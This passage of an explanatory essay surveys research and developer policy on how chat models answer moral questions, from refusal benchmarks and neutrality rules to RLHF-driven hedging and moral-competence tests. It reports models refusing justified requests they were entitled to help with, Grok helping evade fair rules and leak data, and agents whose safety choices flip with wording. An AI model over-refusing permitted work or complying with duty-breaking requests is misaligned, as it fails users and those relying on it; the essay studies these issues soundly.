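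Anthropic published the list of values and their frequencies but not the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers did report some unflattering values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and used them to find probable jailbreaks, in which users had got round the model's safeguards. A larger limit for studying dilemmas is that none of their categories records whether Claude gave a verdict. For example, Claude could strongly support a user's wish to be a good daughter without telling her whether to move back home.

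### Work requests that break a duty

People also give models tasks that raise a moral problem without asking about it. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, from spring 2026, tests models on 100 such situations. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and another in which a doctor tries to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study.

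Recent Claude models were the most deontological in the test, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that involved breaking a duty. The Claude models differed most from the others on honesty, and tended to refuse a task rather than lie. xAI's Grok 4.2 ranked as the most consequentialist. It carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right.

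"Obedient", which The Decoder also uses, seems a better word for this than "consequentialist". A model that does whatever the user asks needn't be weighing outcomes at all, whereas a consequentialist would refuse to hand over the customer data if the leak would do more harm than missing the deadline.

The GPT-5 models had the lowest error rate of any family, 12.8%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error in cases where people could reasonably disagree. These models mostly avoided moral language and reasoned from what the user wanted, though moral considerations may still have influenced them.

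Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour changed the most when the system prompt told it to reason as a deontologist or as a consequentialist. Two companies could therefore build products on Gemini that treat the same request from the same doctor quite differently. Either instruction also made it refuse more often. Across all the models, deontological instructions had a stronger effect than consequentialist ones, perhaps because a duty such as "don't deceive" specifies what to refuse, whereas a model told to "produce the best outcome" has to work that out.

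Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses by majority vote. All three come from companies whose models were in the test, and xAI had no model among the judges. Majority voting prevents one judge from deciding a score by favouring its own family, but it can't remove a preference that all three share, such as one for refusals phrased in moral terms. The compliance figures are probably more reliable than the philosophical labels, because it is easier to tell whether a model handed over the data than whether it based its answer on duties or outcomes.

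### Helping people get round bad rules

A low compliance rate looks admirable when the request is to leak customer data, but *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) sets out to show that it looks worse when the rule itself is the problem. The paper uses the term "blind refusal" for a model's tendency to refuse to help people break rules, whether or not the rules are defensible.

They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. In about one in six, the rule was fair and a model ought to refuse. The others gave one of four kinds of reason for breaking it, which the researchers illustrate with examples like these:

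- **No right to make the rule**: a military junta has imposed a curfew on shopkeepers.
- **Indefensible content**: an employer bans the colour red for no reason.
- **Unfair application**: the authorities fine one street vendor for having no permit and ignore dozens of others on the same block.
- **A justified exception**: a traveller climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport before a flight.

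Every request was for practical help evading a rule, not for help writing a complaint. An automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. The researchers then gave the requests to 18 configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, and had GPT-5.4 classify the replies. Two human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether a reply helped.

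The models helped with 24.6% of the requests where there was good reason to break the rule and 4.2% of those where there wasn't. They were therefore somewhat sensitive to the difference, but they refused about three-quarters of the requests the researchers thought deserved help.

Dangerous information explains some of these refusals. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the cases with a bad rule or a justified exception as needing information that is dangerous in itself, such as information about hacking or fraud. The models refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, which implies that they refused about 87% of the flagged ones. The danger doesn't explain why the models refused most of the unflagged cases. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, writes that the cases involved no prospect of harm, which is hard to reconcile with the check's results. The paper more cautiously says that the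 check may have flagged too many cases.

Replies also counted as refusals if they offered sympathy, general information or a legal route but no way to do what the user had asked. Pointing a tenant with an unfair landlord to the right tribunal may be much better advice than a workaround that gets her evicted, though a legal route is no use to someone living under a junta.

A few of the supposedly justified exceptions are doubtful as well. One example in the definitions is a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, though he knows the rule is just. A model should refuse to help him. The checks were meant to exclude cases like this, and two reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200, so there are probably few of them.

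The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests that deserved help because the rule was bad or an exception was justified, and reasoning made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of these requests, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok is more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. By their own measure, the difference between the two rates, Grok does better than average, at 24.5 percentage points compared with 20.3. By the ratio of the rates, it does far worse, at 1.7 compared with nearly six for the average model. By either measure, helping with a third of the requests it should refuse is a serious fault. The researchers judged that Claude and Gemini performed best.

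The study's most interesting claim is that models often see that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. GPT-5.4 judged that in 56.5% of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience. But human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 gave credit for this too readily, so the true figure is lower. The firmer finding is that the model did not consider the question in about 42.5% of replies, because GPT-5.4's negative judgements were much more reliable.

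Lazar blames GPT's refusals on OpenAI's published rules for its models, but comparing finished products can't isolate the cause. The GPT results are also puzzling because the models gave heavy weight to what the user wanted in Philosophy Bench, yet turned down about nine users in ten in *Blind Refusal*. Wording may partly explain the difference, since a question about how to get round a rule is openly about breaking one, whereas an urgent request for a customer list looks like ordinary work.

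### Hedging in open conversation

Models can also discuss a moral question at length without answering it. Early versions of ChatGPT often said that, as AI language models, they had no personal beliefs or opinions, then listed considerations on each side and left the user to decide.

A small change in wording could remove the disclaimer. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". This wording let a model give a verdict without claiming to hold it, and one answered the trolley question with "Switch" and a brief appeal to minimising harm.

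More recent hedging tends to be in the substance of the answer. *What I learned by making four AIs debate human ethics*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how to balance truth against harm if misinformation could cause panic in a pandemic. Gemini's answer was to balance both and emphasise clear criteria, which commits it to almost nothing. Claude began with "Context matters" but went on to allow limited suppression in an emergency, with someone accountable and a strict end date. This conditional verdict is arguably better than a yes or a no for a question this vague. Only Grok took an absolute position, that truth must never be withheld. The post concludes that the models mirror their creators' philosophies, but a few short answers are far too little evidence for that.

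Newer models still hedge. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models and found that pluralism, or presenting several views without choosing one, is still a default answer to basic questions of theology and ethics. Graham and Noble, who write for an evangelical Christian organisation, call this unhelpful, but a reader with other convictions might welcome it. Scores on ethics changed significantly when they added "according to Christianity" to a question. This is to be expected, because a model can report what a religion teaches without judging whether it is right.

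A balanced answer may also leave out perspectives that some people expect, such as religious ones. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* describes tests of 14 models on hundreds of everyday ethical questions. The models rarely mentioned religion, although many of the 1,125 Americans surveyed expected them to. But when asked directly whether to adopt a particular religious or non-religious identity, the models showed strong preferences, encouraging the user 70% of the time for agnosticism, 61% for Catholicism and 3.1% for Jehovah's Witnesses.

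In some real conversations, models give moral verdicts without hedging. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a group of conversations, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers and drug use. It told users what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its judgements as their own standards. These users kept asking whether something was okay or whether they were doing the right thing. A verdict is the natural reply to such persistent requests for permission, but the people who make them may be the ones who most need help reaching their own judgements.

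### Why a forced choice brings out a firm answer

Part of the difference between open and forced answers arises because forced answers leave no room to hedge. Suppose that when someone asks about the switch case in an open conversation, a model gives a balanced discussion 80% of the time, recommends turning the trolley 15% of the time and recommends leaving it alone 5% of the time. If a researcher allows only "turn" or "don't turn" and nothing else changes, the remaining probabilities are 15 to 5, so the model answers "turn" 75% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it answers "turn" every time. The model now looks certain, although its preference between the two actions hasn't changed.

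Post-training rewards a model for doing what the user asks. It may also reward balance when the user asks about a contested moral question in general terms, especially if the developer has rules on neutrality. But when the user tells the model to answer "A" or "B", choosing becomes part of the task, so the model usually picks one.

Whether a question calls for a decision seems to matter more than whether it is multiple choice. Models in the kidney study almost never used the options that let them avoid choosing, and models asked for a decision in their own words nearly always gave one. The only time models often gave no verdict was when they received a story about a quarrel and no instructions on what to do with it.

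Some forced answers reflect a steady preference and others hardly any, so a forced answer is not necessarily the model's real opinion, nor the hedge a cover for it. The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026) describes a test in which 22 models made twelve ethical choices with no hedging allowed. Answers on which nearly all the models agreed stayed the same when the letters labelling the options were reassigned, while the answers that had looked weakest were the least stable when the question was repeated. The site is run by a machine, so its results are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the larger study of yes-no bias, in which wording mattered most when a model had little preference.

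Lazar describes a more demanding test of whether forced choices are coherent. His group wrote sets of seven statements that differed in one feature, so that each was clearly better than the one before. A set might run from helping one person to helping many. A model then compared each statement with 30 unrelated ones, choosing between each pair 20 times, with the order reversed half the time. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose a better statement more often against the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and one model trained only to predict text scored 10%. Post-training therefore seems to produce preferences that are fairly coherent but still inconsistent in quite a few cases.

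Lazar stresses that he does not expect models' actual choices to match what they say in such tests. *Stated values, revealed habits* goes further, arguing that short, direct questions about dilemmas are a poor guide to behaviour, partly because models may give answers that training rewarded. A model could choose honesty over profit every time in a questionnaire and still write a misleading sales email. Philosophy Bench comes closer to testing behaviour because it gives the model a task to carry out or refuse.

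Someone making a decision can ask for more than either format gives by telling the model to choose, state its confidence, and name the fact that would change its answer.

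## Why developers train models to hedge or stay neutral on moral questions

Chat models nearly always pick an action when asked for a decision, so an inability to choose can't fully explain why they hedge in open conversation. Part of the reason may be that developers want them to. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has published several versions of its document, the Model Spec, since 2024, which show how its rule on moral questions developed.

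### OpenAI's rule on moral questions

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's default behaviours. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates the second with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The ideal model mentions the scientific consensus and, when the user insists, replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI marked as worse a reply that called the claim a misconception, though it asked for feedback on how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation.

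OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) distinguishes moral questions from questions of fact and taste. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should answer plainly wherever there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", such as on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

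Other examples apply neutrality to more ordinary choices. If a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder, the model should give the advantages of both. OpenAI rejects a reply that recommends adoption, because its moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons to use a breeder. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it may answer that it has no opinions, or that the topic is complex, and then give each side's arguments. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI approves a reply in which the model chooses by flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes".

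The 2025 version allows persuasion on request. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, the model should give arguments for taxes. OpenAI rejects the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" It had recommended almost the same reply to the flat-Earth believer a year earlier.

Neutrality is also only a default. Users can tell the model which viewpoint to take, and so can companies that build products on it. In one example, a company has instructed the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model tells the user that it opposes the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

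In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) kept the wording of its rule on moral questions and added a section on respecting people's relationships. In an example from that section, a user who is no longer sure about a partner asks, "Should I break up with him?" The approved reply is that only the user can decide, followed by a question about when the feelings began to change. The rejected reply is that asking the question shows the relationship is over. That reply is easy to reject because the model knows almost nothing about the couple. The right response would be less clear if the user had described months of lying and asked for the model's honest view.

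OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an 18 August 2026 update that covers relationships with teenage users, questions with false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. None of the listed changes concerns moral questions.

### "Adjudicating morality"

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is about which instructions models follow, not how they answer moral questions. It explains, for example, why a model should help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

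The same post also makes a broader argument that does apply to moral questions, which is that models often work in areas with no single answer that everyone can accept as morally correct, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. The first point is plainly true of the trolley problem. The second is more contentious, because a moral realist may think that better reasoning helps people find the right answer, even if some of them still disagree with it.

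### Anthropic's constitution and xAI's patch

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic relies more on good character and judgement than on rules. It wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to divide its confidence among rival moral theories instead of adopting one.

However, Anthropic asks for restraint on divisive public questions, much as OpenAI does. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on both sides of deep disagreements and doesn't normally volunteer opinions about them. This restraint applies mainly to questions like the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Anthropic adds that restraint does not excuse false balance, and that Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

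OpenAI approved the reply "I don't have any opinions on that", whereas Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's approach seems more candid because models show fairly stable preferences when asked to decide.

xAI dealt with one moral question by blocking it. According to Lopatto, in *The questions ChatGPT shouldn’t answer*, an essay for the technology news site The Verge, users found in early 2025 that its model Grok would name Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty. An xAI engineer changed the answer to one in which Grok was "not allowed to make that choice". This was a repair to one embarrassing answer, not a general policy on ethics.

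### The dispute over Gemini

In February 2024, Google suspended image generation in Gemini after it had drawn racially diverse Vikings, popes and American founding fathers. Users were also sharing Gemini's written answers to moral questions. One had asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans woman and former Olympic athlete, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. (To misgender someone is to refer to them as a gender they are not.)

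Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quotes Gemini's reply to a question about misgendering Jenner. Gemini answered no, then called the question complex, with "no easy answer", and began listing considerations. DESIblitz reports that Jenner said she would be fine with being misgendered in the circumstances the question described, and that Musk called Gemini's responses "extremely alarming". Gemini had also replied that there was "no right or wrong answer" to whether Musk's memes were worse than Hitler's killing of millions.

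The reply about Jenner put avoiding misgendering one person above preventing a nuclear war, which hardly anyone would accept, and then hedged as if the question were hard. A model could produce such a reply if it had learned both a strict rule against demeaning people and a habit of calling moral questions complex, but this is a guess. Google did explain the fault in its image generator, and GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* quotes its admission that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended". Training can therefore produce more caution than developers intend, though Google was not discussing moral questions.

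Sundar Pichai promised structural changes in a staff memo, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) quotes his list, which included new product guidelines and more testing. In June 2024, three Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, wrote to Pichai about Gemini's answers on Hamas and on Musk and Hitler. They complained that Google had still made no public statement about the written answers (Senator Lummis's office, 2024).

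There is good evidence that the public dispute over Google's Gemini changed OpenAI's written policy. The February 2025 Model Spec contains an example in which a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and wants only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI approves "Yes" and rejects both "No" and a reply that matches the hedge in Gemini's answer almost word for word. The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reports that the company wanted to consider this question when it updated the Model Spec.

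There is less evidence that ChatGPT learned a principle from the example. When Lopatto tried variations, ChatGPT called misgendering all AI researchers a lesser evil than the end of all life. But when she specified researchers who were not transgender, it answered that misgendering them was unjustified even to prevent a nuclear explosion. The two scenarios had different stakes, and random variation may explain some of the inconsistency. OpenAI's products also did not change immediately when the company released the new text.

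### How rules and ratings become a habit

A written rule affects a model only once the developer uses it in training or puts it in the model's instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of post-training, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict how human raters would score a reply. The developer then adjusts the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

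In 2024, OpenAI planned to give its Model Spec to the raters doing this work and to explore whether models could learn from the text directly. Raters already had written rules by February 2023, when The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reported that OpenAI had shared its rules for human reviewers on controversial topics after right-wing commentators accused it of liberal bias.

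Hedging can emerge from this process even if no rater likes it best. Suppose half the raters support legal euthanasia and half oppose it. Each gives 10 points to a reply that takes their side, 2 to a reply that takes the other side, and 7 to a balanced reply. A reply that takes either side averages 6 points, so the balanced reply scores highest. With these scores, a reply that takes a side scores higher than the balanced one only if more than 62.5% of raters agree with it.

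The next stage can turn this small advantage into a strong habit. In a standard mathematical description of the training, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best balance between the two gives:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r ÷ β)

Here r is the reply's score, and β sets how strongly the penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting behavior. Suppose the model starts by hedging 20% of the time and giving a verdict the other 80%, and β is 0.25. Hedging's one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of hedging by e⁴, or about 55, so the model ends up hedging 93% of the time.

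The result depends on how the developer collects ratings. If raters only choose the better of two replies, a strong dislike counts no more than a mild one. Half of the raters would then choose the balanced reply over a given verdict and half would choose the verdict, so balance would have no advantage unless a guideline told raters to favour it.

Training can also spread hedging to questions that nobody had in mind. A model rewarded for balance on euthanasia might become just as noncommittal when a man asks whether to tell his sister that her husband is cheating. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly in new cases. The company also usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a mismatch may be a delay or a failure.

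### Rival explanations

The published rules show what developers want, or at least what they are willing to defend in public, but they don't establish what causes a particular model to hedge. ChatGPT was already telling users it had no personal opinions before OpenAI published the first Model Spec, so the Spec can't have been the original cause, although OpenAI based it partly on earlier internal documents.

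A developer could test whether guidelines cause hedging by training two copies of one model, giving the raters a guideline on balance for only one copy, and comparing how often each hedges. Cheung and colleagues came closer to such a test than most when they found strong biases towards inaction and "no" only in the chat-trained version of Llama. But they did not measure hedging, and they could not separate the effect of guidelines from that of raters' tastes.

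OpenAI's main public explanation is respect for users' own judgement. It describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, and writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The break-up example fits this aim, since the model's question helps the user think. The coin flip fits it less well, because a user who asks for an opinion is still free to reject it, and the joke doesn't give him one to consider.

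Uncertainty can also justify some hedging, because philosophers disagree about many of these questions. But a model can express uncertainty by giving a view and stating how confident it is. The models Huang tested almost always made clear decisions when he asked for them, so many hedged replies probably don't come from having no preference, though a model with a preference can still have good reason to be uncertain.

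Scale is another reason for restraint. Anthropic's constitution notes that Claude talks to a vast number of people and that every copy of a model has the same parameters, so its mistakes repeat. A chat model could press a bad argument about euthanasia in thousands of private conversations in a day, whereas a newspaper columnist making the same argument is one voice among many. The experiments in which ChatGPT's advice changed people's trolley judgements suggest that this concern is realistic, but they can't show that it led developers to train for neutrality.

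Avoiding legal and political trouble is partly a stated aim. The first Model Spec included the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI", and OpenAI later listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm". Judging from the companies' behaviour, outside critics suspect that such motives matter more than the companies admit. The Week (2024) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's view that chatbots had become more censorious because companies feared being held responsible, even legally liable, for how people use them. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, accused Google of, at best, "abject timidity".

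The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations* makes a similar inference about the February 2025 update. The update came a month after President Trump announced his support for a huge data-centre project involving OpenAI, which is suggestive but not conclusive. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the changes were a response to his administration and said they reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control.

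Political pressure doesn't always favour hedging. In the Gemini dispute, critics attacked Google for not giving plain answers, and OpenAI responded by requiring its own models to give them. A company that feared controversy would want its models to hedge where the public is divided and answer firmly where nearly everyone agrees. A company that cared about autonomy or honest uncertainty would want much the same, so the Model Spec's wording fits all three motives.

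Comparing how models answer different moral questions could help to separate these explanations. The footbridge case divides philosophers but carries little political risk, whereas abortion is both divisive and politically risky. If fear of controversy is the main cause, models should hedge far more about abortion than about the footbridge when users raise both in the same open way. Heavy hedging on a private choice, such as whether to forgive a friend, would suggest more respect for the user's judgement, or a habit of hedging that has spread too far.

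There is little evidence about what raters prefer. Readers in Meincke's study sometimes preferred Appiah's clear recommendations to GPT-4's abstract advice, but paid raters following guidelines may judge differently from people reading a column. The arithmetic above shows only that raters' divided preferences could have produced hedging.

### Neutrality as a moral stance

Lopatto argues that developers can't avoid taking moral positions, because somebody has to decide which questions are debatable and which have a correct answer. OpenAI partly agrees. It tells its models not to avoid polarising topics, because refusing to discuss them is "itself a form of agenda" that favours the status quo. It also warns that its models may stay neutral on things some people consider wrong.

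The dog example shows how a balanced answer can favour one side. Describing shelters and breeders as suited to different needs assumes that the animals in shelters don't create an obligation to adopt. Someone who believes they do will take the reply to mean that adoption is optional. When Lopatto asked about buying from a "puppy mill" instead of a breeder, ChatGPT firmly recommended adoption. She notes that the two terms aren't exact synonyms, and the difference in cruelty may justify a different answer. Still, the user's wording partly determined whether ChatGPT treated the question as open.

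Which moral questions are contested also changes over time. In 1850, American politicians and churches were bitterly divided over slavery, so a model told to stay neutral wherever people disagreed would have given both sides. OpenAI's rule avoids this result by relying on fundamental human rights instead of current agreement. But someone must then decide what those rights are, and both supporters and opponents of euthanasia appeal to rights.

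A defender of neutrality can accept all this. A judge takes a moral position on fair procedure but still has good reason not to announce which party's religion is true. People on both sides can support this restraint because it protects them from a judge who disagrees with them. Similarly, a company might reasonably decline to press its view of euthanasia on hundreds of millions of users, while admitting that this is a moral choice.

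This is a good defence of restraint in general, but it doesn't justify every choice a developer makes about which questions call for neutrality. The developer still has to explain why its model treats dog breeding differently from slavery, and who made that decision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their comments led to some changes, but the company concedes that the studies don't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

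### When balance leaves someone without help

Suppose a woman asks whether to report a friend at work who has been stealing. If the model replies that loyalty and honesty both matter and that the answer depends on her values, she learns nothing new.

OpenAI sets a higher standard for financial questions, one that a merely balanced reply to a moral question would not meet. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, Acme, OpenAI rejects a reply that declines to advise and adds only that the user should consider goals, timeline and risk tolerance. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but it mentions that index funds suit most people better than individual shares, offers to set out the case for and against Acme, and asks what attracted the user to it.

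A model can also refer someone with dizzy spells to a doctor, but no licensed profession decides whether someone should report a friend. Relatives, clergy and counsellors may help, though some people turn to a chat model because they have nobody else to ask.

Developers can reply that a model can help without giving a verdict. It could ask the woman how sure she is about the theft, whether anyone else might take the blame, and whether she could speak to her friend first. Her answers might settle the question. A recommendation also carries a risk, since Landes and colleagues found that people may follow one even when it comes without reasons.

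This reply is convincing when the user has time to think and more than one acceptable option. But if someone's partner is threatening her and she asks whether to leave, "Only you can decide" would be a bad answer. The Model Spec's exception for questions without a valid opposing view seems to allow a direct answer here, but a model trained on the break-up example might not tell this case apart from it.

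Lopatto draws the opposite conclusion from the failures of neutrality, and argues that chatbots should not answer ethical questions at all. She approves of xAI's change to Grok. She thinks people can't outsource thinking about how to live, and that a lonely teenager who believes AI is smarter than she is may struggle to resist a bad answer. But Lopatto doubts that any set of rules could reliably identify ethical questions. A complete ban would also stop a model from pointing out something the teenager had missed. Lopatto herself would talk to colleagues or friends or read a philosopher, and these don't do her thinking for her either.

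OpenAI lets users turn off neutrality by choosing which viewpoint a model argues for, but this solves only part of the problem. The woman whose colleague is stealing is asking because she doesn't have a viewpoint yet.

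## Whether any of this counts as ethical reasoning

A chat model might advise the woman to speak to her friend before going to their manager, since the friend may be able to return the money and someone else may otherwise take the blame. A stranger who had memorised this advice from a magazine could say the same thing, and so could a wise confidant, but the confidant would change the advice on learning that the friend had threatened the last person who spoke up. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of the two a chat model resembles, and about how much users need to care.

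### Moral performance and moral competence

Much of this debate now uses a distinction from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026. A model that produces morally appropriate outputs shows moral performance, but it has moral competence only if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. The stranger with the magazine performs well on one question but has no moral competence.

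The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet, so users need some reason to expect that good answers will continue in untested cases. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, quotes the team's view that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

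Testing for competence is hard mainly because a good answer may only reproduce commentary from the model's training text, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Moral questions also involve many considerations at once, and a competent model has to recognize which details change the answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but not when the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, norms vary between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the roadmap.

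Haas and colleagues propose testing models on new cases designed to expose imitation. In one, a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that the donation resembles incest but has different ethical implications. The child would genetically be the son's half-sibling, yet nobody has sex with a relative. A model that condemns the donation as incest has probably matched the words to a familiar topic. The team would also give a model many versions of each scenario, changing morally relevant details in some and irrelevant ones in others.

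*Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a paired version of the case. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to keep it secret from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Nearly any model should judge these differently, but the pair changes both the method and the secrecy, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model responded to. Adding a secret donation at the clinic and an openly agreed sexual arrangement would give four versions. If a model objected to the secrecy in both secret versions and gave that as its reason, that would be much better evidence of competence.

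May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The roadmap's argument supports a weaker conclusion, because if existing tests can't distinguish competence from imitation, they can't show that a model lacks competence either.

### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

Testing for competence still seems to require someone to decide which answers are appropriate. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the majority view of crowd workers. Only ten asked whether a verdict was reasonable. Thirty-three asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification was what the verdict rested on. (The searches ended in July 2025, so they miss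 much of the recent work on that question.)

Snoswell and colleagues think that researchers should mostly give up on answer keys, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. Combining their judgements into one key can also produce contradictions. Suppose three people agree that a woman ought to keep a promise if, and only if, the promise was binding and keeping it would harm nobody:

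| | The promise was binding | Keeping it harms nobody | She ought to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's judgements are consistent, the majority's are not, so a model that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict the rule everyone accepts.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of one another. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they call an agent reasonable if its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Such an agent is easier to cooperate with because others can predict how it will respond to a given reason.

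This is a better standard for the trolley problem than marking "switch" as correct, but the tester still has to make a moral judgement about where the acceptable range ends, and cultures disagree about that too. Lazar concedes that the range is wide enough to include a libertarian who bases all of morality on selfish non-interference, and he doubts that the standard is high enough for AI systems much more powerful than today's.

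*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether models can justify the verdicts they reach. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, responded to 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the type of argument in each response and asked the critical questions that argumentation theory attaches to it. Someone who argues from consequences, for example, should be able to say how likely the consequences are. Two judge models rated the replies on whether their claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

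All nine models scored well above the minimum. When a defence failed, the reasons were most often relevant but insufficient, and failure was more closely associated with hedging than with length. Models defended the reasoning they wrote before a verdict better than the justification they gave afterwards, in cases where the researchers could compare the two. Each model's justification used a different type of argument from its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

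Henselmans and colleagues expect a facsimile to fail when someone challenges the particular steps of its argument. That seems too confident, because training text contains replies to objections as well as arguments, and a model could imitate both. A barrister can also answer questions about a case without believing in it. The result counts against the idea that models produce only superficial moral language, but it can't show that they reached their verdicts for the reasons they defend.

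*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a companion study by the same team, ignored reasons altogether. Nine models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent monitored a chemical plant and had to decide whether to stop a leak without the manager's approval. In the second, it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could answer a customer's question about data policy directly or send a link. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

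Under one standard, a competent agent must meet four requirements. Its choices should not depend on wording. As the stakes rise, it may switch its choice once but should not switch back. It should choose predictably rather than at random. When everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the agent should take that option.

No model met these conditions across all three jobs. At a single level of severity, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. Chance can't explain a shift that large, because with 100 runs the standard deviation from random sampling is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points. Doing well in one job also didn't predict doing well in another, though three jobs is a small sample.

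Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents may not be the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent whose choices are partly coherent can still be partly trustworthy, and people can guide it towards more coherence. But the experiment is strong evidence against competence in those jobs, since an agent that lets chemicals escape under one wording and stops them under another is not responding only to the danger. Coherence alone would not prove competence either, because even a thermostat is stable and decisive, and nobody credits it with moral reasoning.

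### Competence as responding to reasons

Lazar offers a more positive account. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part of it that concerns moral reasons. The definition is functional, so it depends on what a system can do, not on what it is made of or whether it feels anything.

He divides this ability in two. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Practical competence is being disposed to act accordingly. Either can exist without the other. An ethics professor may know that she should visit her father in hospital and not go, while a man who couldn't explain any moral principle visits his without hesitation. Snoswell and colleagues believe current models resemble the professor, understanding morality far better than they act on it.

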